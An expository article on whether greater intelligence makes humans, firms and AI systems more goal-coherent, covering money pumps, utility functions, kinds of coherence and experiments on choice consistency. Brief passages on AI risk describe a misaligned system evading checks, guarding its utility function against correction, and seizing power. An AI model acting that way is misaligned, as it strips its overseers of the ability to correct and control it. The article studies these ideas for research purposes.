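# Whether more intelligent humans and organizations show more coherent goals

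## The question and why it is asked

Coherence is a broad term for how far an agent's behaviour fits together, whether the agent is a person, an animal, a company, a public agency or a computer program. Researchers who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether agents become more coherent as they become more intelligent, and several well-known arguments about advanced AI assume that they do. Nobody can yet observe a machine far more intelligent than every human institution, so both sides argue from agents they can observe, especially clever individuals and large organizations.

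The disagreement is mostly about one kind of coherence, unity of goals, which is the extent to which an agent's activities serve one objective or a few connected ones. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early statement of one side in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He claimed that self-improving AI systems will tend to clarify their goals and represent them as a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes. He expected this of sufficiently advanced systems of any design.

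The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein took the other side in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023). He observed that humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they pursue inconsistent goals, change them over time and constantly sabotage themselves. He saw no clear sign that smarter people do this less. A commenter made a similar point about organizations in the discussion under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), a critical reply to later work by Sohl-Dickstein and others. The commenter thought Google was probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it is plainly more capable.

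Sohl-Dickstein also gave the name "supercoherence" to what he thinks the first side takes for granted, which is behaviour much more coherent than that of any human or human institution. The argument he had in mind is that developers will build machines as intelligent as the smartest humans, then far more intelligent ones, and that these will be extremely effective at achieving whatever goal they have, so a goal that differs even slightly from human values will lead to disaster. The claim about effectiveness assumes supercoherence, because a machine that overthrows governments to make more paperclips has to be very intelligent and also has to direct all of that intelligence at making paperclips.

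### Goals, utility functions and money pumps

A goal is an outcome that an agent acts to bring about. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal, whatever the goal is and however the system works internally. His example was a robot that plays chess. If its owner also wants it to play checkers, the robot needs some way to weigh one game against the other.

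A utility function weighs outcomes by giving each one a number. Suppose a win at chess is worth 3 and a win at checkers 2, and the robot has a 50 per cent chance of winning at chess and a 90 per cent chance at checkers. Multiplying each value by its probability gives an expected utility of 1.5 for chess and 1.8 for checkers, so a robot that maximizes expected utility plays checkers. In general, an option's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its utility.

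An agent with a utility function need not store any numbers. Economists usually mean only that it chooses as if it were maximizing such a function. One function can also cover many unrelated goals, as long as the agent trades them off consistently, so an agent can have a utility function without having unified goals. The idea can even become almost empty. AI Impacts noted in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that any history of behaviour fits some utility function, namely one that ranks that history highest.

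Some sets of preferences over a fixed list of options fit no utility function, and the standard illustration is the money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagined an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers full to associate, and associate to assistant, because each time the extra prestige outweighs a small loss of salary. But the candidate also prefers assistant to full, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the prestige, so the preferences form a circle. A corrupt dean, who has already offered the full professorship, charges $20 for each exchange.

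| Trade | Contract given up | Contract received | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full professor, $5,000 | Assistant professor, $6,000 | $20 |
| 2 | Assistant professor, $6,000 | Associate professor, $5,500 | $40 |
| 3 | Associate professor, $5,500 | Full professor, $5,000 | $60 |

The candidate welcomed every trade but ended up with the original contract and $60 less. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to assign a higher number to the full professorship than to the associate professorship, a higher number to the associate than to the assistant, and a higher number to the assistant than to the full. The candidate lacks choice consistency, meaning choices that could all come from one stable ranking of the options.

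A candidate who knows the dean's whole plan can avoid the loss, because they can see that the second trade leads to the third, and so back to the full professorship with less money. They prefer the assistant post to that, so they take the first trade and stop. Gustafsson accepted this, but described another version in which foresight does not prevent the loss. Applied to the same three posts, that version begins with the dean offering to end the matter at once if the candidate pays $20 and keeps the full professorship. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers the associate post, and after a second refusal, the assistant post. A candidate who reasons backwards knows that they would swap full for assistant at the last offer. The second offer is therefore a choice between associate and assistant, and they would take associate. That makes the first offer a choice between the full professorship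 minus $20 and the associate post, so they pay. Refusing all three offers would have left them with the full professorship without paying anything.

Omohundro and others think that the threat of such losses makes capable agents more consistent. Even if they are right, a money pump tests only whether an agent's choices are consistent. The candidate could avoid the dean's money pump by settling on any fixed order of the three contracts, and still have a career, a family and a garden that compete for time every weekend.

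### Cognitive ability and capability

"More intelligent" can mean having more cognitive ability, which intelligence tests and similar tests of reasoning measure in people, or having more capability, which is how well an agent can bring about results across many tasks. Someone with an excellent test score may get very little done because they have no money, no staff and little stamina. An organization such as a water company cannot take an intelligence test, but it is capable of supplying a city with water.

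Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar distinction for machines. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) defines "powerful AI" by a list of properties. Only the first, "pure intelligence" above that of a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, resembles a test score. The others concern the means to act: internet access and control of a computer, the ability to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, control of laboratory equipment, and millions of copies that run at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed and can work together or separately.

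Researchers do not always keep to this distinction. In his 2023 survey, for instance, Sohl-Dickstein used "capability" to mean something close to raw ability and asked raters to disregard how effectively an entity uses it. Elsewhere he gave a rough formula for effectiveness, in which the capability an agent can apply to an objective is its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. Suppose one agent has 100 units of raw capability and applies 60 per cent of them coherently to its main objective, while another has 300 units and applies 30 per cent. The first applies 60 units to the objective and the second applies 90. The second agent is much less coherent but still gets more done, so incoherent goals do not by themselves make an agent weak.

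The worry about AI concerns capability, meaning what an agent can do in the world. Research on people tends to compare levels of cognitive ability, because test scores are easy to collect from individuals. Organizations have no such scores, so research on them tends to compare size, structure and results. These differences complicate any comparison with AI. A finding that people with higher scores choose more consistently would need a further argument before it supported any claim about more capable agents.

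### Three hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that greater capability makes goals more coherent. Omohundro considers a system that can rewrite its own software. Better algorithms would benefit it for the rest of its future, but a mistake that altered its goals would do lasting damage, so it has reason to study itself closely before changing anything and to spell out any goals its builders left implicit in the code. If those goals conflict, it has to decide how much weight to give each, and it then has reason to protect the result. The argument's weakness is that it assumes the system starts with goals definite enough to be worth protecting. A system with a loose collection of habits might never begin the process.

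There is also a commercial argument for the same conclusion, which does not depend on self-modification. Commenters on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* pointed out that AI companies train models to keep to a task for longer and longer, and measure progress by how long they can. A system that solves new problems in many steps has to keep those steps directed at the problem. This is a good reason to expect persistence within a task, but a weaker reason to expect that all of a system's tasks will come to serve one end.

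Amodei disputes the assumption that AI models focus single-mindedly on one narrow goal. He reports that Anthropic's researchers find a wide range of humanlike motivations in them, inherited from the human writing they are trained on. In the same passage, he says that AI systems become more coherent over long periods as they become more capable, because longer tasks require it. He seems to mean that more capable models are better at pursuing the goal of a single task, but don't have one goal across everything they do. If so, the two statements are compatible.

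The second hypothesis is that more capable agents have more goals, and that these goals fit together less well. Sohl-Dickstein reasoned that pursuing only one well-defined goal is a very strong constraint on a system, and that more intelligent systems are more complex, which makes the constraint harder to satisfy. New abilities also make new projects possible. The commenter who mentioned Google suggested that an infant has perhaps five possible actions and uses them well enough to get food and sleep, whereas an adult may take up acrobatics without connecting it to anything else in life.

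*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) contains a stronger claim, that strict maximization would itself reduce intelligence. A language model that ruled out every line of thought not directly relevant to its utility measure would be less creative and less adaptive, even in pursuing its own objective. This seems right about a crude maximizer, but a better one could explore widely and still have a single objective, because exploration would help it reach that objective.

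The third possibility is that capability and unity of goals are unrelated. Sohl-Dickstein drew intelligence and coherence as separate axes of a chart, with an example machine at each of the four corners, so an agent could in principle have any combination of the two. Unity would then depend on other things, such as what a system's training rewarded or how many parties share control of an organization. According to AI Impacts, one reason to take this seriously is that arguments for a pressure towards coherence apply only to agents with preferences that their own choices might thwart, and some possible agents may have no such preferences. If this hypothesis is correct, people could not infer how unified an AI's goals are from how capable it is, and would have to examine each system separately.

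The relationship may also change direction at higher levels of intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein, who favours the second hypothesis, conceded that sufficiently intelligent agents might examine their own behaviour and make it more coherent. Evidence from humans could then be accurate about humans but misleading about machines well above the human range of intelligence.

### What depends on the answer

The answer bears on how AI systems might fail. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI systems will fail by systematically pursuing goals that nobody intended, or by taking nonsensical actions that further no goal. In a well-known example of the first kind of failure, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours because that is the quickest way to run the trials. For the second kind, Hägele and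 colleagues imagined an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

Both kinds of failure are catastrophes, but they call for different precautions. A system that steadily pursues a wrong aim may cooperate until that aim conflicts with human interests, and it has a reason to evade any check that would stop it. Sohl-Dickstein expected an incoherent system's faults to be visible at every stage of development. Those faults are also not directed at defeating safeguards, so ordinary industrial safety methods, such as backups and independent checks, should work better on it.

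Coherence also affects how easily a system can be corrected. If a single objective governs a system, its developers could in principle correct it by finding and fixing that objective. Omohundro noted that changing a system's utility function changes all its later behaviour, but he also expected the system to guard that function, which would make the repair hard to carry out. A system with many loosely connected tendencies has no single objective to fix, so its developers might remove one bad tendency and leave the others untouched.

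Having several goals can also restrain an agent. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, wrote that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He concluded that even if power is useful for many goals, this does not show that an AI would seize it at the expense of everything else. But the restraint depends on what the other goals are. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* presents the US Congress as a counterexample, because with the power to achieve almost anything, it would effectively pursue useful intermediate aims despite its internal disorder. On this view, a lack of unity changes the kind of danger but does not remove it.

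Three kinds of evidence from humans bear on the hypotheses. In choice experiments, economists give people a series of budgets or gambles and check whether all their choices could come from one stable ranking. In studies of expert judgment, chiefly the 2023 survey, specialists judge how intelligent or how coherent various people, institutions, animals and machines are. Researchers who study organizations examine whether firms and public agencies, which pool the abilities of many people, act on consistent aims.

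## Different things called coherence

The word "coherence" is used for at least five properties, each of which can vary without the others. An economist who checks a shopper's choices, a rater who judges a company and an engineer who runs one test on an AI model a hundred times may all report how coherent their subject is, but they assess different properties.

### Five properties

Choice consistency means having one stable ranking behind all one's choices, and a money pump tests for it. An observer checks for it by fixing a list of options, watching the agent choose among them several times, and looking for reversals and circles. The observer needs more than one choice because any single choice fits some ranking.

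An agent's goals can be more or less unified. How unified they are depends on what the agent's activities are for, so an observer cannot judge it from a record of choices alone.

An agent's behaviour is self-undermining when some of its actions defeat its other actions or aims. The blog post *Counting-down vs. counting-up coherence* (tsvibt, 2022) lists several forms, such as doing something one day and undoing it the next, pushing and pulling on a door handle at the same time, and switching back and forth between two tasks when finishing one first would be more efficient.

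An agent has stable goals if it keeps the same goals over time. Some discussions of AI include this stability in their definition of coherence. *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, for example, argues against a standard that includes final goals that never change.

The last property is that an agent does the same thing whenever it faces the same task from the same starting point. Engineers can easily test an AI model for this because they can restart it as often as they like, whereas a person remembers the previous attempt. Hägele and colleagues used a related measure, error-incoherence, which concerns only a model's errors. After criticism, a member of their team wrote in the discussion under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name than coherence.

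### How the properties come apart

A thermostat set to 20 degrees has all five properties. It turns the heating on when its sensor is colder than that and off when its sensor is warmer, and it will do the same tomorrow unless someone moves the dial. But it has only two possible actions, so it has few ways to be inconsistent. Its apparent aim also depends on its surroundings. It would leave the heating off in a cold room if a candle were warming its sensor.

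Suppose an office building has one thermostat that heats the rooms whenever they are below 22 degrees and another that cools them whenever they are above 20. At 21 degrees both systems run, and each uses energy cancelling the other's work. The building has a single purpose, comfort, and behaves the same way every day, and its only failure is that the two systems work against each other.

A person who teaches, sings in a choir, grows vegetables and sits on the town council lacks unity of goals if none of these activities serves any of the others. They may still be very well organized. If another hour in the garden is worth about as much to them as another hour of singing, they gain nothing by moving time between the two, and their choices can fit one stable ranking of ways to spend a week.

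Choice consistency can also fail on its own. AI Impacts gives the example of someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. Suppose they are only offered these fruits at a canteen, which serves apple or pear on Monday, pear or quince on Tuesday, and quince or apple on Wednesday. Their choices form a circle, like the academic's with the three contracts, but every day they get the fruit they prefer of the two, and no choice undermines another.

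*There are no coherence theorems* makes a related point about agents with gaps in their preferences. Someone might be unable to decide between working as a nurse and working as a teacher, even if the teaching job came with a $100 bonus. They might swap teaching with the bonus for nursing or, if they had started with nursing, swap it for teaching without the bonus. No utility function fits both choices, because the first requires nursing to rank above teaching without the bonus and the second requires it not to. If they made both swaps in a row, they would lose $100. They can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already given up. So an agent can avoid undermining itself without a single complete ranking of its options.

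A commenter under the 2026 reply described a harder case, a person who keeps making and abandoning the same commitment, although their record shows that they won't follow through. If the commitment is to run before work, their aim of getting fit may stay the same for years, and the cycle may repeat in the same way every time. But the money they spend on shoes and race entries in January is wasted when they stay in bed in February. An observer who treats running and staying in bed as two fixed options will also record a reversal of choice.

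Instability does not always cause waste of this kind. A violinist who retrains as a doctor at thirty has changed goals once, perhaps after getting everything they wanted from the violin. AI Impacts describes a company that goes through three chief executives with different views on everything, so it tries to expand into textiles one week and cut everything outside its central business the next. The company wastes effort because each change comes before the earlier work can produce results.

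Sameness across attempts is perhaps the least connected to the other things called coherence. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock will lose every round to an opponent who notices. A player who chooses each move at random with equal probability will, on average, lose no more often than they win against any opponent. This second player pursues one stable aim as well as possible, but behaves differently from game to game. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* gives the opposite example of a broken AI model that is perfectly uniform but useless, because it gives the same answer to every question.

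Google is hard to classify. With ten employees it had essentially one product, a search engine, and ten people can settle most conflicts in a conversation. It now runs search, phones, maps, cloud computing and much else, and some people who have worked there were struck by how hard it was to make it all fit together. Glazkov (2021), whose job included spotting problems across Google's teams, wrote in *The challenge of coherence* that engineering, product and leadership problems each have a decent chance of being solved, because experts have built careers around them. He had begun to notice a different kind of problem, which he called the challenge of coherence. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Do organizations have to get slower as they grow?* (2022), former Google product manager Alex Komoroske discussed, among other things, why organizations struggle to set a guiding aim that is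 plausible, coherent and good all at once. These are insiders' impressions, not measurements. Whether Google is coherent also depends on how one describes its goals, because if every product serves profit, the company may be as unified as it ever was.

The table gives a rough judgment of each case, including a student who learns theorems without connecting them. The entries for Google are guesses.

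| Case | Choice consistency | Unity of goals | Free of self-undermining | Stable goals | Same on each attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, until someone moves the dial | Yes |
| Person with many balanced projects | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Person who keeps abandoning a commitment | No | Possibly | No | Aim yes, plan no | Yes, the cycle repeats |
| Student with unconnected theorems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
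| Google with ten employees | Mostly | High | Mostly | Over short periods | Unknown |
| Google now | Partly | Low, unless profit counts as the one goal | Less than before | Partly | Unknown |

The student scores the same as the thermostat on the five properties, but her understanding of mathematics plainly lacks something that none of them captures.

### Relative and absolute coherence

The student example comes from the commenter who compared Google with its earlier self. In the same discussion, the commenter proposed the terms relative and absolute coherence for the distinction the example illustrates. Relative coherence is how well an agent coordinates its parts, compared with what small rearrangements of them could achieve. Absolute coherence is how much the agent can put together at all. A thermostat has almost perfect relative coherence, because it has nothing to rearrange, but almost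 no absolute coherence.

tsvibt had drawn a similar distinction in 2022. "Counting-down" coherence starts from an ideal, perfectly efficient agent and subtracts every waste and missed opportunity, while "counting-up" coherence starts from a rock and adds everything the agent can combine to get things done. One of tsvibt's examples of counting up is a construction crew that digs trenches, pours concrete, raises a frame and finally puts on a roof. Most of the stages in between are useless as a home, so the work is only worth doing if the crew can carry it through to the end. The same crew may order too much concrete and leave its roofers waiting for a week, which lowers its score when counting down. The commenter's version sets an easier standard than tsvibt's, since it compares an agent only with slightly better arrangements of what it already has and not with perfection.

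Greater capability can raise absolute coherence while lowering relative coherence. Suppose the student knows five theorems, and each pair has a connection worth understanding. She understands eight of the ten connections. She then memorizes five more theorems from a textbook without connecting them to anything. She can now solve problems she couldn't solve before, but ten theorems make 45 pairs, so the share of connections she understands has fallen from 80 per cent to about 18 per cent.

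The same arithmetic applies to companies. Ten employees make 45 pairs of people who might need to coordinate, and 100,000 employees make about 5 billion. A company that grows this much could coordinate far more work than before and still miss a larger share of its opportunities to coordinate.

An agent may also have good reason to leave its parts disorganized. Another commenter pointed out that making oneself more coherent takes effort away from pursuing one's goals. If a team can spend a month merging two duplicate billing systems to save $1 million, or use the month to build a product that earns $5 million, it should build the product and leave the duplicate systems in place. This makes relative coherence hard to define, because the merger no longer looks like a missed opportunity once one counts what else the engineers could have done with the month.

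tsvibt expected the two kinds to rise together in the end. On that account, a mind starts out like an octopus whose arms each deal with their own surroundings, and it becomes unified as it finds analogies between activities and applies what it learned in one place to another. The more it can combine, the harder it becomes for an onlooker to point out its mistakes. This is plausible for the student, who may spend the next term connecting her ten theorems. But if she memorizes new ones faster than she connects the old ones, the gap will keep growing. So the direction depends on the relative speed of two processes, and neither the commenter nor tsvibt measured them.

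Relative coherence differs from unity of goals, but the commenter conflated them. The commenter's signs of coherence included whether an agent's parts work in coordination, whether it takes the gains available to it, and whether all its activities make sense as work towards one purpose. The teacher who sings and gardens does well on the first two and badly on the third. The commenter later accepted that the list might have mixed in other concepts as well.

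### The three questions in the 2023 survey

Sohl-Dickstein's survey of expert judgments has a similar problem. He told his coherence raters that he was asking one question in several ways, hoping to make it less ambiguous. He asked how well one can explain the entity's behaviour as an attempt to optimize "a single fixed utility function", how well the behaviour fits "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals", and to what degree the entity is not "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

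A commenter in the 2026 discussion expected most people to think the questions about a utility function and a set of goals are about whether an agent wants something fairly specific and well defined. On that reading, a thermostat is far more coherent than Google, because anyone can state its aim in a sentence. The question about a hot mess is about whether parts of the agent work against each other. An agent with very complicated values could rate as incoherent on the first two questions but coherent on this one.

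A rater who looks for one clear aim may judge the would-be runner more coherent than the teacher, because the runner wants to get fit and the teacher wants four unrelated things. A rater who looks for internal conflict will judge the teacher much more coherent. The two raters could agree on every fact about both people and still rank them in opposite orders. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* suggests that some raters may also have been thinking about whether an entity contains distinct subpersonalities.

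If raters mostly looked for a simple aim, it would not be surprising if they ranked more intelligent entities as less coherent, because these entities can pursue more complicated goals, and more of them at once. Such a ranking would not show that more intelligent entities act against their own goals more often.

### Why almost any behaviour fits some utility function

Taken literally, the survey's question about a single fixed utility function has the same answer for every entity, because some utility function fits whatever the entity does.

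If the canteen customer's options are simply apple, pear and quince, no ranking fits the three choices. But an observer may describe the options by day as well as by fruit, so that Monday's apple and Wednesday's apple are different outcomes. There are then six outcomes, three that the customer took and three that they left. A utility function that assigns 1 to each fruit taken and 0 to each fruit left fits every choice. This finer description might even be sensible if the customer likes variety.

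An observer can fit a utility function to any behavior. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. Some arguments about AI hold that an agent that departs from expected utility theory must be following a dominated strategy, which means that some other strategy never does worse and does better in at least one situation. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah argues that even if this is right, it does not follow that an intelligent agent will pursue goals in any ordinary sense, since the twitching creature satisfies the theory too.

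The claim has content only if one decides beforehand what the utility function may depend on. The post *a simple toy coherence theorem* allows utility to depend only on the final state. Suppose an agent can walk between any two of three rooms, A, B and C, at every step, and only its final room matters, but it always stays where it is. When it starts in A, it ends there although it could have ended in B, so A must be at least as good as B. The same reasoning starting from B shows that B must be at least as good as A, so the two rooms are equally good, and by the same argument so is C. The only utility function that fits this behaviour assigns every final room the same value, and any behaviour would be optimal under that function.

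The problem would disappear if utility could also depend on the steps along the way, because an observer could then credit the agent with a reward for every step on which it stays put. The general theorem is that behaviour fits only the empty utility function, which values all final states equally, exactly when contradictory choices of this kind link all the possible final states, directly or through a chain. If the agent makes small mistakes and only comes close to the best available outcome, contradictory choices between two states show that their values are close, but not that they are equal. The theorem doesn't cover agents that are unsure what state they are in, which includes most real agents.

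So the claim that an agent maximizes utility has a definite meaning when the agent acts now to bring about results much later, and the observer has named the kind of result in advance. The theorem cannot prove that an agent cares about such results. For example, a pianist who wants to play a whole sonata cares about the sequence of notes, and an observer who looked only at the final state of the piano would miss this.

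AI Impacts expects the odd cases to be rare in practice, because AI systems with anything like preferences will probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points or clicks. Pressure towards consistency would then tidy up those preferences rather than replace them with strange ones. For instance, a creature that values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve than to start caring about one exact sequence of trades. This is a reasonable guess, but it depends on what builders train the systems to do rather than on the mathematics of utility.

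Experiments on people avoid much of the difficulty because the economist fixes the options, usually amounts of money or goods, before anyone chooses. A participant's choices can then fail to fit any sensible utility function over those options.

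## Cognitive ability and consistency of economic choices

In the most direct version of these experiments, economists give someone money to divide between two goods, then change the prices and have them choose again. Suppose bread costs $1 a loaf and milk costs $2 a carton, and a shopper with $10 buys two loaves and four cartons. The next day bread costs $2 and milk costs $1, and the shopper spends another $10 on four loaves and two cartons.

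| Prices | Cost of two loaves and four cartons | Cost of four loaves and two cartons |
|---|---|---|
| Bread 1, milk 2 | 10 (bought) | 8 |
| Bread 2, milk 1 | 8 | 10 (bought) |

On the first day, the shopper bought two loaves and four cartons when the same money would have paid for four loaves and three cartons. They therefore seem to prefer two loaves and four cartons to four loaves and three cartons, and so also to four loaves and two cartons. On the second day, they bought four loaves and two cartons when the same money would have paid for three loaves and four cartons, one loaf more than they bought on the first day. This implies the opposite preference. If the shopper always likes more bread and more milk, no utility function fits both purchases.

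These purchases violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). A buyer reveals a preference for the bundle they bought over any other bundle they could have afforded at the time. In symbols, someone who buys bundle x₁ at prices p₁ reveals a preference for it over x₂ if p₁·x₁ ≥ p₁·x₂, where p·x is the total cost of bundle x at prices p. These preferences can form a chain, such as from x₁ to x₂ and from x₂ to x₃. If revealed preferences lead from one bundle to another, directly or through a chain, GARP requires that the second bundle cost no more than the first at the prices at which the second was bought.

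The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, some utility function fits all of them. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) pointed out that GARP assumes nothing about what it is reasonable to want. It requires only that the person can rank all the bundles and that the ranking contains no circles.

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, but some violations are much worse than others. The Afriat index, a score from 0 to 1, measures how bad they are by counting only a fraction of the buyer's money. At 90 per cent, each of the shopper's budgets falls from 10 to 9, which is still more than the rejected bundle's price of 8, so the conflict remains. At 80 per cent, each budget is 8, exactly the price of the rejected bundle. The shopper might then like the two bundles equally, so the conflict disappears. The index is the largest fraction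 at which no conflict remains, so this shopper scores 0.8.

These purchases also make the shopper a money pump. A trader who knew their habits could buy each bundle on the day it costs 8 and sell it to them on the day they pay 10 for it. The trader would make 4 on the two bundles, a fifth of what the shopper spends.

### Why economists simulate random choosers

A high score means little if a careless person would have scored just as well. Suppose prices never change, and the shopper spends 10 one day and 20 the next. Even random choices would score 1, because the shopper could not have afforded the second day's purchases on the first day's budget, so the two days' choices cannot conflict.

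Choices can conflict only if the budgets overlap and each offers some combinations that another does not. Economists check whether a set of budgets is demanding enough by having a computer choose at random from each one and scoring the results. Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 participants this way. The average score was 0.659, and all of the simulated participants violated GARP at least once.

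The 1,182 real people in the experiment averaged 0.881, about two thirds of the way from random choice to perfect consistency. More than half scored above 0.925, compared with about 5 per cent of the simulated participants. But only 269 people, or 23 per cent, had no violations.

Someone can get a perfect consistency score and still choose badly. In this experiment participants divided points between two accounts, and 29 of them put everything, or almost everything, in the same account each time. Someone who always puts everything in the same account gets a score of 1, because their choices fit a utility function that depends only on that account. But each account had the same chance of paying out, so whenever the other account was cheaper, they could have had a larger payout at the same odds. To catch mistakes of this kind, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices,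 with the two accounts swapped, and scored the combined set, which lowered the average to 0.733.

Simple rules can also produce high consistency scores. Someone who found the task confusing could split the points equally every time and never contradict themselves. They would be consistent partly because they make so few decisions, while a person who thinks hard about each budget has more chances to make a choice that conflicts with an earlier one.

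### The Dutch panel

Choi and colleagues recruited participants from the CentERpanel, an online survey panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Another 190 people started the experiment but did not finish it, nearly half of them aged 65 or over, and 968 never logged in. Correcting statistically for who took part left the results almost unchanged.

Each participant made 25 decisions. In each one, the computer drew a line on a chart, and the participant chose a position on it, which set how many points went into a blue account and how many into a red one. The computer then selected one account at random, and only the points in that account counted. One sample line in the instructions allowed 20 points in blue and 41 in red, or 55.4 in blue and 17.6 in red, so each extra point in blue meant giving up about two thirds of a point in red. The second option averages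 36.5 points instead of 30.5, but its worse outcome is 17.6 points instead of 20.

A cautious person might take the first option and a bold person the second, and neither would be wrong. The experiment tests only whether the 25 choices are consistent with one another. Participants did not learn the result of any round until the end, when the computer picked one round at random and paid a quarter of a euro for each point.

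Consistency differed slightly between groups. The differences below are between people who are alike in the other recorded characteristics, such as occupation and household.

| Group | Compared with | Difference in average Afriat index |
|---|---|---|
| Vocational college or university education | Lowest education group | 0.026 higher |
| Household income of €5,000 a month or more | Under €2,500 a month | 0.033 higher |
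| Aged 65 or over | Aged under 35 | 0.051 lower |
| Women | Men | 0.024 lower |

The poorest group wasted about 3 per cent more of their budget through inconsistency than the richest group. Together, the recorded characteristics accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in scores. Most of the differences were between people of the same age, sex, income and schooling.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers gave 50 budgets of this kind to students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley. Their scores averaged 0.954, well above the Dutch public's average, even though more budgets give people more chances to contradict themselves. The Berkeley group was probably more academically able, but they also worked in a laboratory, where it is harder to click through the rounds without paying attention.

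In the study's best-known result, a test score one standard deviation higher went with about 18 per cent more household wealth, comparing households with similar current income, education and family structure. Choi and colleagues limited this analysis to households in which the person who took the test was at least 35 and also managed the money. Other versions of the analysis gave figures from 15 to 19 per cent, the range they had already reported in a 2011 version of the paper. The 18 per cent estimate comes from only 517 households, and its margin of error runs from roughly 3 to 33 per cent.

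The link with wealth suggests that the index measures more than skill with a computer mouse, because a family's wealth depends on many decisions over many years. The link barely changed when the researchers also controlled for past income, attitudes to risk and scores on a personality test for conscientiousness. More consistent people were also more likely to own their home, which Dutch tax rules strongly favour. But none of this proves that consistent choices made them richer, since someone who pays careful attention to numbers may both do well in the experiment and read mortgage terms closely.

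### How closely consistency follows cognitive ability

Education and income are poor proxies for cognitive ability, since people stay in school or earn a high salary for many other reasons. The Dutch study has little direct evidence on ability. The panel had given some members a short test of reasoning with visual patterns, but almost everyone got the same score, so the researchers left it out. They did use the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions that each invite a quick wrong answer. One asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people think of 10 cents first, but the answer is 5 cents.

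Among the 467 people who took both tests, the correlation between the number of correct answers and the Afriat index was 0.19. If both scores followed bell curves, the person with more correct answers in a random pair would also be the more consistent one about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the scores were unrelated.

*Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment* (Burks, Carpenter and colleagues, 2009) studied 1,000 trainee truck drivers. It tested consistency with lists of choices instead of budgets. For example, every row of a list might offer a choice between the same gamble and a sure payment that rises from $1 in the first row to $10 in the last. A consistent person takes the gamble while the sure payment is small, then switches to the payment and never switches back. According to Choi and colleagues, the study found a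 correlation of about 0.22 between IQ and this kind of consistency, which is close to the Dutch figure despite the different test and very different group of people.

*Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025) is the most detailed study. The researchers tested 308 people in university laboratories at St Andrews and Bonn. Participants chose between lotteries with prizes of up to 24 pounds or euros. Each participant saw 15 sets of two to four lotteries five times each, making 75 decisions. The score was the smallest number of choices the researchers would have to disregard for the rest to fit one ranking.

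Participants then answered 16 questions from a public test of cognitive ability, four each on verbal reasoning, sequences of letters and numbers, patterns, and the rotation of three-dimensional shapes. People with higher total scores were slightly more consistent, with a correlation of 0.12. The correlation was highest for verbal reasoning, at 0.17, followed by 0.11 for sequences and 0.04 each for patterns and rotation. Dohmen and Gerasimou called this part of their work exploratory, and since they compared many combinations of questions, the differences between the types of question may be partly due to chance.

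| Study | Participants | Measure of ability | Measure of consistency | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 467 Dutch adults | Three reflection questions | Afriat index | 0.19 |
| Burks and colleagues | Trainee truck drivers, from a sample of 1,000 | IQ | Switching no more than once in a list | About 0.22 |
| Dohmen and Gerasimou | 308 people at two university laboratories | 16 reasoning questions | Number of choices that do not fit | 0.12 |

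These figures probably understate the true relationship. Both scores are rough measures, since ability was tested with three questions and consistency with 25 clicks. If random error made up half the variation in each score, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2. Students also vary less in ability than the public does, which tends to lower a correlation. In the laboratory study, many people answered all four verbal questions correctly, so the test could not measure differences among them.

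Even a correlation of 0.4 would leave most of the variation unexplained, and some of the rest is associated with gender and field of study. Dohmen and Gerasimou found that women were about 10 percentage points less likely than men with the same test scores to be fully consistent in a round of 15 decisions. Economics and business students were about 15 points more likely to be consistent than humanities students with the same scores, perhaps because they had learned about lotteries and expected values in their courses.

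These results are evidence against the idea that more intelligent people are less coherent, if coherence means choice consistency. They are weaker evidence against Sohl-Dickstein's view, which is mainly about inconsistent goals and self-sabotage, because a person can make perfectly consistent choices (an Afriat index of 1) and still ruin their own plans. They also give only limited support to the claim that greater ability makes agents more consistent, because the link is weak and does not show that ability is the cause. Someone who concentrates harder, or is more comfortable with charts and percentages, may do better on both the ability test and the choice task.

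### Learning to be consistent

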